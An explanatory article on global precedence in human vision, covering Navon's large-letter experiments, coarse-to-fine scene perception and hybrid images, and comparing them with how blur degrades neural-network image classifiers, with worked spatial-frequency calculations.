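# Global precedence in human vision and the sensitivity of image classifiers to blur

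## What blur removes from an image

Global precedence is the psychological finding that people perceive the overall form of a figure or scene before its parts, and that the overall form interferes with their reports of the parts. David Navon demonstrated it in 1977 with large letters made of small ones. People can also usually tell a kitchen from a street in an out-of-focus photograph, even when blur has removed the parts altogether. An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "oven" or "bicycle". For years, even good classifiers lost accuracy quickly under blur that people hardly notice, and newer ones have closed the gap unevenly. Comparing people with classifiers requires measuring how much a given blur removes and being careful about what the psychological findings imply.

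### Spatial frequency

If a striped awning fills a photograph and its pattern of one light and one dark stripe repeats ten times from left to right, the stripes have a spatial frequency of 10 cycles per image. Narrower stripes have a higher frequency.

According to a theorem that goes back to Joseph Fourier, any image equals a sum of smooth, wave-like stripe patterns, each with its own frequency, orientation, contrast and position. Converting an image into these patterns and back loses no information (Nayar, 2022, *Image Processing II*). *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity Function* gives the example of a beach, where the boundary between sand and water is coarse, low-frequency information, while the pole of a parasol several metres away requires high frequencies. A sharp edge needs both low and high frequencies. Removing the high frequencies leaves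 the edge in the same place but turns it from a step into a ramp.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard approximation that amplitude in natural images falls off with frequency as 1/f, so that power, its square, falls off as 1/f². A component at 40 cycles per image then has a tenth of the amplitude of one at 4 cycles, and a hundredth of the power. There are many more fine components than coarse ones, which partly offsets this difference. But in an image 224 pixels square, the components below 17 cycles per image still hold roughly 60% of the energy (the variation in brightness around the average), though they are fewer than 2% of the total. Details with little energy can still be important. The print on a medicine bottle, for example, holds very little of a photograph's energy but may be the only thing in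 it that matters.

### Gaussian blur, with a worked example

Low-pass filtering removes high spatial frequencies and keeps low ones. Gaussian blur is the most common version in experiments. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, where a neighbour d pixels away gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). The weights add up to one, so the image keeps its average brightness. The standard deviation σ, in pixels, sets the width of the blur. The weight falls to about 1% of its central value at a distance of 3σ, so at σ = 2.5 each pixel blends with others up to seven or eight pixels away.

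If the input is a pure wave pattern, the output is the same pattern at lower contrast. That makes it possible to describe the whole effect with one curve, the transfer function, which gives the fraction of the amplitude that gets through at each frequency. The textbook chapter MIT's *Blur Filters* gives it for a Gaussian as exp(−w²σ²/2), with w in radians per pixel. In cycles per pixel, w = 2πf, and the formula becomes

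H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

Setting H to ½ and taking logarithms gives 2π²σ²f² = 0.693, so half the amplitude survives at f ≈ 0.187/σ. At σ = 2.5 that is about 0.075 cycles per pixel, or one cycle about every 13 pixels. Across an image 224 pixels wide, the input size for many classifiers, this comes to about 17 cycles. Amplitude falls steeply but not abruptly around this frequency, with 84% surviving at half the frequency, 6% at double and 0.2% at triple.

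"Removes" is slightly loose, since the formula never reaches zero, but it's close enough in practice. An ordinary greyscale file has 256 levels of brightness. Beyond about 48 cycles per image, even a pattern that ran from pure black to pure white varies by less than one level after blurring, and rounding removes most of that variation.

The σ in this formula counts pixels, and pixels are not a fixed share of a picture. The same σ therefore means a severe blur on a small image and an invisible one on a large image:

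| Image width (pixels) | Half-amplitude point at σ = 2.5 (cycles per image) | σ needed to match the 224-pixel case |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| 224 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 512 | 38 | 5.7 |
| 4,000 | 300 | 45 |

Anyone who reads that a model "fails at σ = 3" needs to know the image size before the number means anything.

For a human viewer the picture also has a size in the eye, which vision scientists measure in degrees of visual angle. Three degrees is roughly the width of a passport photograph at arm's length. If the 224-pixel image spans 3 degrees, 17 cycles per image works out at about 5.6 cycles per degree. (In the experiments that Wolff and colleagues used, people saw images of 256 pixels across the same 3 degrees, which moves the half-amplitude point for σ = 2.5 up to 6.4.)

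### Blur in cameras and in resized files

Cameras produce less regular blurs. Defocus spreads each point of the scene into a disk shaped like the lens opening, and the disk grows as the object moves away from the plane of focus. Motion blur smears each point along a line, or along an irregular path if the photographer's hand shakes, and mostly spares detail that runs parallel to the movement. Zoom blur occurs when the camera zooms or moves towards the scene during the exposure, and it smears everything outwards from a centre that stays fairly sharp. Downsampling, or shrinking, stores the picture in fewer pixels. Recording one cycle takes at least two pixels, so an image 32 pixels wide can't hold anything finer than 16 cycles across, close to the half-amplitude point in the worked example. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the usual method for shrinking, which is to blur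 the image before dropping pixels, because otherwise fine patterns show up as false coarse ones.

A disk of radius r has the same spread as a Gaussian with σ = r/2, which helps when comparing experiments that use disks with ones that use Gaussians. The match is only approximate, because averages with hard edges don't always weaken finer patterns more than coarser ones. MIT works through the simplest case, a plain average over three pixels. It removes a pattern that repeats every three pixels, but a finer one that repeats every two pixels keeps a third of its contrast, with light and dark swapped. A Gaussian always weakens finer patterns more and never swaps light and dark. Two Gaussian blurs in a row are equivalent to a single one whose σ² is the sum of their σ² values, so a photograph that already has a blur of σ = 2 ends up with a σ of about 3.2 after a test blur of σ = 2.5.

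### What people can see

The standard tool for measuring how much of this loss a person would notice is the contrast sensitivity function. An experimenter shows a striped pattern at one spatial frequency and lowers the contrast between light and dark until the viewer can only just detect it. Sensitivity is the reciprocal of that threshold contrast, so a pattern that people can only just detect at 1% contrast has a sensitivity of 100. Sensitivity plotted against frequency forms a rough upside-down U. The peak usually lies between 2 and 6 cycles per degree, according to *Noise Provides New Insights on Contrast Sensitivity Function*.

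The right-hand end of the curve marks the finest detail the eye can see. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, measured this limit with a display that slid on rails towards and away from 18 observers. For black-and-white patterns in the centre of vision, the average was 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree, well above the 60 pixels per degree implied by the optician's 20/20 standard. Ten degrees to the side, the limit was 2.3 times lower.

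The blur in the worked example halves contrast at 5.6 cycles per degree, near the upper end of the band where people see best, and removes nearly all contrast from about 11 cycles per degree up to the visual limit of 47. Given time to look, anyone with normal eyesight would notice the blur. If people still recognise what the picture shows, they do so without detail they would ordinarily see.

The visibility of blur to a person depends on viewing distance. From eight times as far away, the same picture spans less than half a degree, its half-amplitude point rises to about 45 cycles per degree, and the blur more or less disappears. A classifier receives only pixels and has no viewing distance. There also isn't really a single contrast sensitivity function. In *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024), a model fitted to data from 18 studies, sensitivity varies with colour, brightness,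 the size and timing of the pattern, and its place in the visual field. Brief flashes shift the peak towards low frequencies, and at 200 milliseconds the curve starts to look like a blur filter. Wolff and colleagues make use of this resemblance.

### How a classifier is trained and scored

The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training uses a large collection of labeled photographs. The network turns each photograph into one score per category, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The training program computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that penalty. One pass through the collection is called an epoch, and training from scratch typically takes dozens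 of epochs.

Accuracy is the share of photographs held back from training for which the classifier's most probable category is correct. Many papers also report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the five most probable. The confidence score is the probability the classifier assigns to its most probable category. Training doesn't guarantee that predictions with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, especially on pictures unlike the training set.

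Blurred pictures are also unlike the training set. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, point out that ImageNet, the collection used to train most of these classifiers, consists of photographs that people chose to upload to a sharing site, often the best of several attempts. The held-back test photographs come from the same source, so high accuracy on them is little evidence of accuracy on blurred ones.

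Their measurements also show why the table of image sizes matters. They resized photographs so that the shorter side was 384 pixels, applied a Gaussian blur of σ = 4, and then fed the results at different sizes to VGG-16, a widely used network of the time. Shrunk to 256 pixels, the blurred photographs gave a top-5 accuracy of 62%. Enlarged to 512, they gave 20%. Sharp photographs scored 91% at both sizes, so the enlargement by itself did no harm. Every blurred picture held the same number of cycles per image in both runs. The blur was twice as wide in pixels, though, and pixels are the units in which the network's filters work. (A defocus disk of radius 8, which has the same spread as σ = 4, gave 61% at the smaller size, so the conversion holds up well there.)

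The first layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network, slides filters three pixels wide and tall over the whole image, and each filter responds wherever its pattern occurs. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output, and so on, so later layers combine information from wider areas. A vision transformer starts by cutting the image into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It can relate every patch to every other from the first layer on, but the detail inside each patch still goes into the calculation, and the design doesn't make the network prefer the coarse layout. At σ = 2.5, blur mixes pixels over a width of about 15, which is five of VGG-16's first filters side by side, or about one transformer patch.

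### Three claims that are easy to run together

Writers on this subject often conflate three separate claims: that people process the whole before the parts, that they use low spatial frequencies before high ones, and that coarse information is enough for recognition. Any one of these could be true without the others.

"Whole before parts" describes an order in time, not frequency. Inferring "low before high" from it requires the further assumption that low frequencies carry the global form and high frequencies the local detail. *Is Coarse-to-Fine Strategy Sensitive to Normal Aging?* (Musel, Chauvin and colleagues, 2012) states this assumption explicitly. It often holds, but one exception is a large circle made of tiny white dots on grey, each with a thin black rim that exactly offsets its brightness. The circle is a global shape, yet a moderate blur averages every dot into the background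 and the circle vanishes.

The coarse-to-fine hypothesis holds that vision uses low spatial frequencies before high ones. Musel and colleagues tested it on 46 people, half of them around 20 years old and half around 68. Each trial showed a 150-millisecond film of a single scene in six steps, either from low frequencies to high or the reverse, and the viewer pressed a key for "indoor" or "outdoor". Viewers answered faster when the film began with low frequencies (620 milliseconds against 635), with error rates of 4 to 5% for both orders. The advantage came from outdoor scenes (607 against 638); for indoor scenes, both averages were 632. The effect is real but small, and it depends on the scene. The evidence is also indirect, because the experimenters imposed the order. Since every film also contained high frequencies, the experiment can't show whether the low ones would have been enough by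 themselves.

Tolerance of blur depends on whether coarse information is enough to answer a question about an image. Researchers can test this by permanently removing the high frequencies, giving people unlimited time, and measuring whether they still answer correctly. The result will vary with the question, since telling indoors from outdoors takes much less detail than telling two breeds of terrier apart. Someone could process the whole and the low frequencies first but still need the detail to settle on an answer. That person would show global precedence but be unable to answer from a blurred photograph.

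A classifier may fail on a blurred picture because the picture no longer contains enough information or because the network doesn't use what remains. Vasiljevic and colleagues separated these causes by training VGG-16 for three more epochs on a mixture of sharp and defocused photographs. Its top-5 accuracy under the radius-8 disk rose from 61% to 87%, against 91% for sharp pictures. Most of the information had therefore survived the blur, but the original network, trained on sharp photographs, had failed to use it.

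## Navon's large letters made of small letters

The claim that people process the whole before the parts gained its standing mostly from one set of experiments. In *Forest Before Trees*, Navon (1977) proposed that perception starts with the rough structure of a scene and works towards the detail, so that a scene is "decomposed rather than built up". The paper illustrates this with a picture of a crescent next to a star. In Navon's account, a viewer first registers a single blob and its place in the frame, then splits it into two blobs side by side, and finally recognises a crescent and a star.

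Navon treats a scene as a hierarchy of parts within parts, and a feature is more global the higher it sits in that hierarchy. In a face, the arrangement of the eyes, nose and mouth is more global than the shape of the nose, which is more global than the shape of a nostril.

Navon's reasons were mostly about what would make a good visual system. The eye sees only a small central area sharply at any moment, but crude information from the rest of the scene can guide where to look next. The scene also keeps changing, and when a viewer has time for only part of the analysis, a rough idea of the structure is more useful than a few isolated details. Coarse results also narrow down what a detail could be, since an ambiguous smudge in the middle of a face is probably a nose.

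These arguments make global-to-local processing sensible but don't show that people do it. The earlier evidence didn't rule out guessing, as one of Navon's own experiments illustrates. Navon briefly showed people a picture of a clock with Greek letters for numerals and sleeved arms for hands. Everyone identified the clock, but recognition of the details was below chance. People know what clocks look like and don't expect Greek letters on them, so they could have guessed the whole from a few fragments. A fair test needs wholes and parts that are equally familiar and complex, and a whole that gives no clue to its parts. A large H made of small S's meets both conditions.

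### The four experiments

In the first two experiments, students heard a voice say "H" or "S" and pressed a key to show which, while a distracting figure flashed on a screen. Experiment 1 used ordinary single letters and confirmed that seeing the wrong letter slows the response to the heard one. Experiment 2 used large letters made of small ones, shown for 80 milliseconds. Response times depended strongly on whether the large letter matched the voice, but not measurably on whether the small letters did. It turned out afterwards that 15 of the 18 students had not noticed any small letters. They thought the figures might consist of dots or blocks.

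Navon ran a control session to test whether the small letters were simply too small to see. Each was an eighth of the size of the large one, or about 0.4 degrees tall in the smaller of the two display sizes. When the same students saw one small letter by itself in the centre of the screen, it interfered with their responses to the voice about as much as a large letter did. So a letter of that size is legible enough to interfere, but it stopped interfering when it was part of a larger figure. The small letters may still have been harder to see within the figure, because a lone letter in the centre of the screen has no neighbours to confuse it with and falls where vision is sharpest.

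Experiment 3 dropped the voice and asked people to report what they saw. In some blocks of trials, 14 students reported the large letter and in others the small ones. The figure appeared for 40 milliseconds in one of four places, so that nobody could fix their gaze on a single small letter in advance, and a square of dots then covered it to cut processing short. The level that the students were supposed to ignore could show the same letter (consistent), the other letter (conflicting) or a rectangle (neutral). These were the mean times for correct responses, in milliseconds:

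| Students reported | Neutral | Consistent | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small letters | 573 | 581 | 664 |
| Large letter | 462 | 471 | 477 |

Students responded to the large letter about 110 milliseconds sooner than to the small ones, even when the letters didn't conflict. They took 83 milliseconds longer to report the small letters when the large letter conflicted with them than when it matched, and all 14 students were slower. Conflicting small letters added only 6 milliseconds to reports of the large letter, a difference well within chance, and slowed only eight of the 14. A matching large letter didn't speed up reports of the small ones (581 against 573 milliseconds), so the large letter affected those reports only by slowing them when it conflicted.

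Although the students knew which level to report and had an incentive to be fast and accurate, they could disregard only the small letters, not the large one. This is what one would expect if the large letter is identified first. By the time a student has made out the small S's, the large H is already competing for the response, whereas a student reporting the H has usually answered before the S's can interfere. Navon concluded that global processing is a necessary stage before finer analysis, which goes a bit further than the data. The students evidently processed the large letter when they didn't want to, but it doesn't follow that they had to process it to read the small ones.

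In Experiment 4, which made both levels relevant to the task, sixteen students judged whether two patterns were the same or different. Each pattern consisted of nine small squares in three clusters of three. The clusters formed a triangle pointing up, down, left or right, and so did the squares within each cluster. With brief exposures, students who saw the patterns one after the other detected 88% of differences in the large triangle and 72% of differences in the small ones. For patterns shown together, the figures were 80% and 54%. Size again did not explain the gap, because students who saw single clusters on their own judged them more accurately than they had judged the large triangles.

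### Conditions that weaken or reverse the effect

Navon expected global precedence to have limits, and remarked that someone who stands close enough to a forest will probably see a tree. Psychologists spent the next decades finding out where those limits lie, and Kimchi (1992) reviewed the results in *Primacy of Wholistic Processing and Global/Local Paradigm*. Kimchi distinguishes precedence from advantage, though the two often go under one name. Precedence is the hypothesis that global properties come first in time. Experimenters measure advantage, which consists of faster responses to the large figure and interference from it, and which might have causes other than precedence.

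Whether people respond faster to the large letter or the small ones depends strongly on the figure's visual angle. Kinchla and Wolfe (1979) mixed figures between 4.8 and 22.1 degrees tall and found that people responded faster to the large letter only when it spanned less than about 7 degrees, or some 8 centimetres at arm's length. Above that, they responded faster to the small letters. In another experiment the limit was about 10 degrees. Acuity is probably the reason, since the strokes of a very large letter lie far from the centre of gaze while some of the small letters lie near it. Navon and Norman (1983) tested this with large C's and O's whose elements all lay on the rim, equally far from the centre. The large figure then had the advantage at both 2 and 17 degrees.

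Kimchi's review reports more mixed results for the other conditions. When people know exactly where the figure will appear, they respond faster to the small letters, though several laboratories found a global advantage even with a fixed position. Paquet and Merikle (1984) showed letters for 10, 40 or 100 milliseconds and found purely one-way interference only at 10 milliseconds. At the longer exposures, each level interfered with the other, but people still identified the large letter faster. Other experimenters found purely one-way interference at longer exposures.

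A more serious difficulty is that the effect depends on the number of elements. When Martin (1979) built a large letter of the same size from fewer, more widely spaced small ones, the advantage passed to the small letters. This may be partly because a few scattered pieces form a poor letter. But Kimchi, in *The perception of hierarchical structure* (2015), also describes an experiment that tested more directly which level registers first. Viewers saw a figure for between 40 and 690 milliseconds and then judged whether two further figures were identical. People make this judgement faster when the pair resembles what they have already registered in the first figure, so varying the exposure shows which level registers first. When the figure had many small elements, its overall shape registered at brief exposures and the elements only later, but with a few large elements the order was reversed.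 The whole therefore does not always register before the parts, even in these simple figures. In other tests, the changeover came at around seven elements.

Rezvani, Katanforoush and Pouretemad (2020), in *Global precedence changes by environment*, pooled 51 studies to see which properties of the display matter most. They identified 28 such properties, ten of which had enough comparable data. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the spread of the results, corrected for small samples.

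| Property varied | Participants | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different shape at the two levels | 420 | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| Distance from the point of gaze | 82 | 0.79 | −0.20 to 1.76 |
| Size of the large figure | 86 | 0.79 | 0.17 to 1.41 |
| Target at the same level as on the previous trial | 351 | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.87 |
| Objects or letters | 185 | 0.62 | 0.25 to 0.98 |
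| Spatial frequency content | 214 | 0.60 | 0.18 to 1.01 |
| Left or right of the point of gaze | 473 | 0.59 | 0.47 to 0.70 |
| Large figure filled or outlined | 62 | 0.40 | −0.47 to 1.26 |
| Space between the small figures | 72 | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.64 |
| Conceptual difference between the levels | 100 | 0.33 | −1.17 to 1.73 |

These numbers measure how much each property changes people's performance, not how strong global precedence is. Three of the intervals contain zero, including the one for distance from the point of gaze, so that property's place near the top of the ranking means little. Exposure time is missing because it wasn't among the ten properties with suitable data.

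### Differences between individuals and cultures

Most of the experiments so far had at most a few dozen participants. Gerlach and Poirel (2020), in *Who's got the global advantage?*, ran a version of Experiment 3 on 337 right-handed psychology students in Denmark. For each student they calculated how much faster the responses to large letters were, and how much a conflicting large letter slowed the responses to small ones, both in units of the spread of that student's response times. The speed advantage averaged 0.58 and the interference 0.59, so Navon's two main findings hold up well. Conflicting small letters also slowed responses to the large one, but only by 0.14, an effect that a study of 14 students would have been unlikely to detect.

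Individuals varied widely, however. With 0.2 as the smallest effect counted, 83% of the students had a speed advantage for the large letter and 91% suffered interference from it. About one student in six therefore had no real speed advantage, or had the opposite. If both effects came simply from the large letter being available earlier, students with a bigger head start should have suffered more interference, but the two effects were unrelated across students, with a correlation of 0.03.

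*Local and global processing* (Davidoff, Fonteneau and Fagot, 2008) found a larger difference when it compared 36 adults of the Himba, a semi-nomadic people in northern Namibia, with 17 students in London. Each trial showed a target, such as a large square made of small crosses, above two other figures. One shared the target's overall shape and the other its small elements, and the participant chose the one that looked more like the target. The Himba chose the figure with the same overall shape in 23% of trials, and the students did so in 86%. The Himba could certainly see the large shapes. When one option matched the target at a single level and the other didn't match at all, a separate group of Himba picked the matching one about equally often whether it shared the overall shape (72%) or the small elements (77%).

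Nobody timed these choices, so they are limited as a test of Navon's hypothesis. A person might register the large square first and still decide that the crosses are the more important resemblance. The result does challenge the idea that everyone spontaneously favours the overall shape. The preference for detail was not a general style of seeing, however. The same 36 people also had to tell normal photographs of faces from distorted ones, a task that is easy with upright faces because viewers take in the arrangement of the features. The Himba did as well as a Western comparison group with upright faces, but with upside-down faces they fell to 48%, about chance, while the Western group scored 77%.

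Davidoff and colleagues suggested the lack of reading and writing and long practice at telling cattle apart by their markings as possible causes. De Fockert, Caparos and colleagues (2011), in *Reduced Distractibility in a Remote Culture*, attributed the Himba's local bias to an unusual ability to attend to one thing and shut out its surroundings. But remoteness and lack of schooling can't be the whole explanation, because African participants with access to education and modern goods also favoured the small elements on a similar matching task in *The local perceptual bias of a non-remote and educated population*.

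### Is a large letter a whole?

Kimchi objected that Navon's figures don't test whether people see wholes before parts. The parts of a large H are two uprights and a crossbar. The small S's make up those strokes, but replacing them with dots wouldn't change the H, so they aren't parts of it in the way a nose is part of a face. Navon therefore compared a larger unit with smaller units, and relative size alone might account for the large letter's advantage.

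Kimchi proposed distinguishing global properties from holistic ones. A global property belongs to a higher level of the figure, like the roundness of a face as opposed to the roundness of an eye. A holistic property depends on how the parts relate to each other. Four lines can have closure, for example, because together they enclose a space that none of them encloses alone. Closure doesn't depend on the figure's size. The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century, who held that a whole differs from the sum of its parts, were making a claim about holistic properties.

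Kimchi describes an experiment with figures in which the large shapes differed in either closure or the tilt of their lines, and so did the small shapes, in every combination. People sorted the large shapes faster than the small ones when the small ones differed only in tilt, but not when the small ones differed in closure. In a related test, people found it hard to tell a square from a diamond, or a plus sign from an X, although the lines in each pair run in different directions. They found it much easier to tell a square from a plus sign, which has lines in the same directions but encloses nothing.

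There is decent evidence that people give priority to certain relations between parts and that they respond sooner to the larger level of a figure, but neither finding establishes the other. Kimchi's objection also applies to photographs, because the layout of a kitchen is a relation between its parts, while Navon's experiments are mainly about scale. Navon acknowledged part of this difficulty in a 1981 paper, conceding that nobody can strictly test global precedence without knowing what the units of perception are.

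### In perception or in the response

Psychologists also disagree about whether the large letter's advantage arises while people are perceiving the figure or while they are choosing an answer. Navon attributed it to perception, proposing in 1977 that people analyse the global level first and the local level only if they need to. In 1981 Navon allowed that both analyses might run at once, with the global one finishing sooner.

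Miller (1981) had people search for a target letter that could appear at either level. The small letters strongly affected response times even when the large letter was the target. Miller inferred that information from both levels becomes available at the same time and that the decision process then favours the large letter. Boer and Keuss (1982) compared speed with accuracy and found no early advantage for the large figure, which also suggested that its advantage arises at a later stage of processing.

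Hughes and colleagues (1984), however, made the two levels equally visible and found that the size of the global advantage still changed with the brightness of the display. It is hard to see why choosing between two keys should depend on brightness. Kimchi also pointed out that a late effect need not have a late cause. If the large letter reaches the decision stage early, it will cause competition between responses there, even though the effect began in perception. The 2015 chapter reports that the dispute is still open, though Miller and Navon had published a joint paper in 2002 on how response processes can magnify an effect that begins in perception. That compromise seems the most plausible, and it fits the finding that what people attend to can strengthen or weaken the advantage.

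### Letters without low spatial frequencies

Spatial frequency might explain all of this. If a Navon figure fills an image 224 pixels tall and each small letter is 28 pixels tall, a Gaussian blur of σ = 10 pixels leaves about 96% of the amplitude of a pattern that repeats once per large letter, but only about 8% of one that repeats once per small letter. The large letter stays readable and the small ones nearly disappear. If vision also processes low frequencies faster than high ones, global precedence would follow without any need for hierarchies or wholes.

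Navon rejected the simplest form of this idea, that low spatial frequencies are processed faster in absolute terms. If they were, enlarging a figure should speed up responses to all of it, but making the patterns three times as large in Experiment 4 had no such effect. That argument doesn't rule out an effect of relative frequency, in which the lower frequencies in a figure are processed before the higher ones.

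A more direct test removes the low frequencies, which is the opposite of blurring. Lamb and Yund (1993), in *The role of spatial frequency in the processing of hierarchically organized stimuli*, did this by giving the bright lines of each small letter a dark outline, like the rimmed dots in the earlier circle that vanishes under blur. The figures then contained virtually nothing below 3 cycles per degree and very little up to 6, but people could still make out the large letters from the positions of the small ones. Twelve people looked for an H or an S, which could be either the large letter or the small ones, while the other level showed an A or an E.

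In blocks where most targets were large letters, people responded to large letters about 150 milliseconds faster than to small ones with ordinary bright figures. Without low frequencies, this advantage shrank to about 35 milliseconds because responses to the large letters slowed while responses to the small ones did not. A second experiment with 16 people and fixed positions showed the same pattern, with the advantage falling from 85 to 38 milliseconds. Much of the speed advantage therefore depends on low frequencies.

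The interference behaved differently. In this design an A resembles an H and an E resembles an S, so a large E slows responses to a small H. In the first experiment such mismatches slowed responses by an average of 89 milliseconds with ordinary figures and 74 without low frequencies. Large letters interfered with small ones even in blocks where most targets were small and people responded faster to the small letters. Navon's explanation, that the large letter interferes because it arrives first, can't account for that, and neither can a version in which low frequencies arrive first or suppress the high ones. The result also agrees with the finding that the two effects were uncorrelated in the Danish students.

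Other filtering experiments gave mostly similar results for speed but conflicting results for interference. Lamb and Yund report that Badcock and colleagues (1990) eliminated both effects by filtering out the low frequencies, while Hughes and colleagues (1990) found that each level interfered with the other. Hubner (1997) cites an experiment by LaGasse (1993) in which the global advantage also disappeared without low frequencies.

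Low spatial frequencies, then, seem to supply much of the head start, but perceiving an overall form takes more than sensitivity to them. Kimchi points to two people with integrative agnosia, a condition after brain damage in which a person can see the pieces of an object but struggles to combine them. Both had normal sensitivity to low and high spatial frequencies but still had trouble seeing the large shape in figures made of many small ones.

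## Scenes shown for a fraction of a second or at 32 by 32 pixels

Navon's letters are an awkward test of the coarse-to-fine hypothesis, because the large letter differs from the small ones in size as well as in spatial frequency. Hybrid images, which Philippe Schyns and Aude Oliva introduced in *From Blobs to Boundary Edges* (1994), avoid this problem. They combine the low spatial frequencies of one photograph, such as a city, with the high spatial frequencies of another, such as a highway. Both scenes fill the whole frame, so neither is a part of the other. A viewer sees the sharp outlines of the highway from close up, and the city when squinting or stepping back.

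Schyns and Oliva wanted to explain why people identify a scene as fast as they identify a single object, although a scene contains many objects, some of them half hidden or in shadow. If viewers had to identify the objects first, scenes should take longer. They proposed that each kind of scene has a typical layout that a few blurry blobs can convey. For example, a city has many closely packed vertical shapes, and a highway has few. Viewers would use the layout to recall what they already know about such places, then use the details to confirm or correct this first estimate.

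### What people see in a hybrid image

*Attention to local and global levels of hierarchical Navon figures* (Brand and Johnson, 2014) describes the first experiment. Viewers saw a sample picture for 30 or 150 milliseconds, then an ordinary photograph, and said whether the two matched. Some samples were hybrids of a coarse scene and a fine one, either of which could match the photograph. People were more accurate when the coarse scene matched at 30 milliseconds, and when the fine one matched at 150. Other samples contained only a coarse scene or only a fine one, and people did well with both kinds even at 30 milliseconds, so at that duration fine detail was at a disadvantage only when a coarse scene competed with it.

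The second experiment showed two hybrids in quick succession, with one scene going from coarse to fine and the other from fine to coarse. Viewers mostly named the scene that had started coarse, but in 29% of the sequences they named the other one, according to Musel and colleagues. Musel and colleagues' own films of single scenes showed a similar overall advantage for coarse-first order. Older viewers took 665 milliseconds to classify outdoor scenes that started coarse and 706 for those that started fine, but showed no reliable difference for indoor scenes. The 23 young adults were 17 milliseconds faster with coarse-first films overall, and the type of scene made no reliable difference.

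The simplest explanation would be that the coarse scene reaches the mind first. Oliva and Schyns (1997), in *Coarse blobs or fine edges?*, tested this with hybrids that combined frequencies below 2 cycles per degree with frequencies above 6. Their pictures were 6.4 degrees wide, so the limits come to about 13 and 38 cycles per image. Fifteen people saw a picture for 30 milliseconds, then a mask that cut processing short, and then an ordinary photograph that they had to name as fast as possible. If the first picture contained the same scene as the photograph, they should name it sooner. These were the mean naming times, in milliseconds:

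| First picture | Same scene | Different scene | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 661 | 733 | 72 |
| Coarse content only | 672 | 709 | 37 |
| Fine content only | 682 | 714 | 32 |
| Hybrid, coarse scene matches | 696 | 721 | 25 |
| Hybrid, fine scene matches | 674 | 721 | 47 |

A single hybrid sped up the naming of both its scenes, by 25 and 47 milliseconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Both the coarse and fine scales were therefore available after 30 milliseconds. The coarse scale may still become available very slightly earlier, but that can't be the whole reason people prefer it.

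Oliva and Schyns then showed that a minute's experience can reverse the preference. Twenty-four people named scenes in films lasting 135 milliseconds. In the first six films, one scale contained a scene and the other contained noise. The scene was always coarse for half of the people and always fine for the other half. Twelve true hybrids followed without announcement. People who had started with coarse scenes named the coarse scene in 73% of the hybrids, and people who had started with fine scenes named the fine one in 72%. Only one of the 24 had noticed that any picture contained two scenes. Several of the others said the pictures had looked noisy, as if seen through a dirty window.

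The scene that people overlooked still affected their later responses. In a further experiment, 12 people who were unaware that the hybrids contained two scenes named the coarse one 91% of the time. When the fine scene they had missed appeared in coarse form on the next trial, more than a second later, they named it 29 milliseconds faster than otherwise. Their visual systems had evidently registered both scales, although they reported, and apparently experienced, only one.

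Brand and Johnson repeated the hybrid experiments with the same four kinds of scene and the same frequency limits, after equalising the brightness and contrast of the photographs. Ten students picked the category of each hybrid from a list of four. They chose the coarse scene in 73% of trials at 32 milliseconds and in 69% at 150, so they did not switch to the fine scene at the longer exposure. One possible reason is that the white noise shown after each picture is a weak mask for photographs, which would have given viewers longer than the nominal 32 milliseconds to process the picture. That might explain why the results were similar at the two exposures, but not why viewers mostly chose the coarse scene at both.

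The wording of the task seems to matter as much as the exposure. Eight other students saw a single word after each hybrid and said whether it fitted. They were more accurate when the word named the fine scene, scoring 2.7 compared with 2.1 for the coarse scene on a scale where 0 means guessing, but they answered about 55 milliseconds sooner when it named the coarse scene. When people chose freely with nearly identical pictures, they favoured the coarse scene.

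Brand and Johnson had fourteen students compare either the large or the small letters of two Navon figures before seeing each hybrid. The students identified the coarse scene faster after comparing large letters than after comparing small ones. The effect reversed when most of the low frequencies in the Navon figures were suppressed. The benefit therefore probably came from using low frequencies to read the large letters, rather than from attending to something large. This agrees with Lamb and Yund's finding that much of the speed advantage for large letters depends on low frequencies.

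### A coarse guess that guides the analysis of detail

The usual explanation of a coarse-to-fine order starts with two pathways from the eye to the brain. The magnocellular pathway, named after its large cells, carries low spatial frequencies quickly. The parvocellular pathway has smaller cells and carries high spatial frequencies more slowly. *The neural bases of spatial frequency processing during scene perception* (Kauffmann, Ramanoël and Peyrin, 2014) reviews an account in which the coarse signal passes through the visual cortex at the back of the head and reaches parietal and frontal areas early. These areas can then roughly divide the scene into its main components. The result travels back to the occipito-temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, which completes recognition. It also guides the analysis of the fine detail that is still arriving.

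The neuroscientist Moshe Bar has developed the idea into a model of how people recognise objects. In *Flexible time course of spatial frequency use during scene categorization*, Wiesmann, Caplette and colleagues (2021) summarise his view that low frequencies allow "initial guesses" about both the object and the scene around it. For example, a blurry upright shape on a pale surface beside a blue band might be a parasol, a person or a post, and the scene is probably a beach. The viewer then uses high frequencies to choose between these few candidates. Besides proposing that low frequencies are used first, Bar proposes that they are enough by themselves to identify a scene as a beach.

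Some parts of this account have more direct evidence than others. Recordings from other primates directly support the two pathways and their different speeds, and show that many cells in the primary visual cortex prefer particular frequencies. The route through parietal and frontal areas is an inference from recordings in those animals. Kauffmann and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet investigated the corresponding circuit in people looking at scenes.

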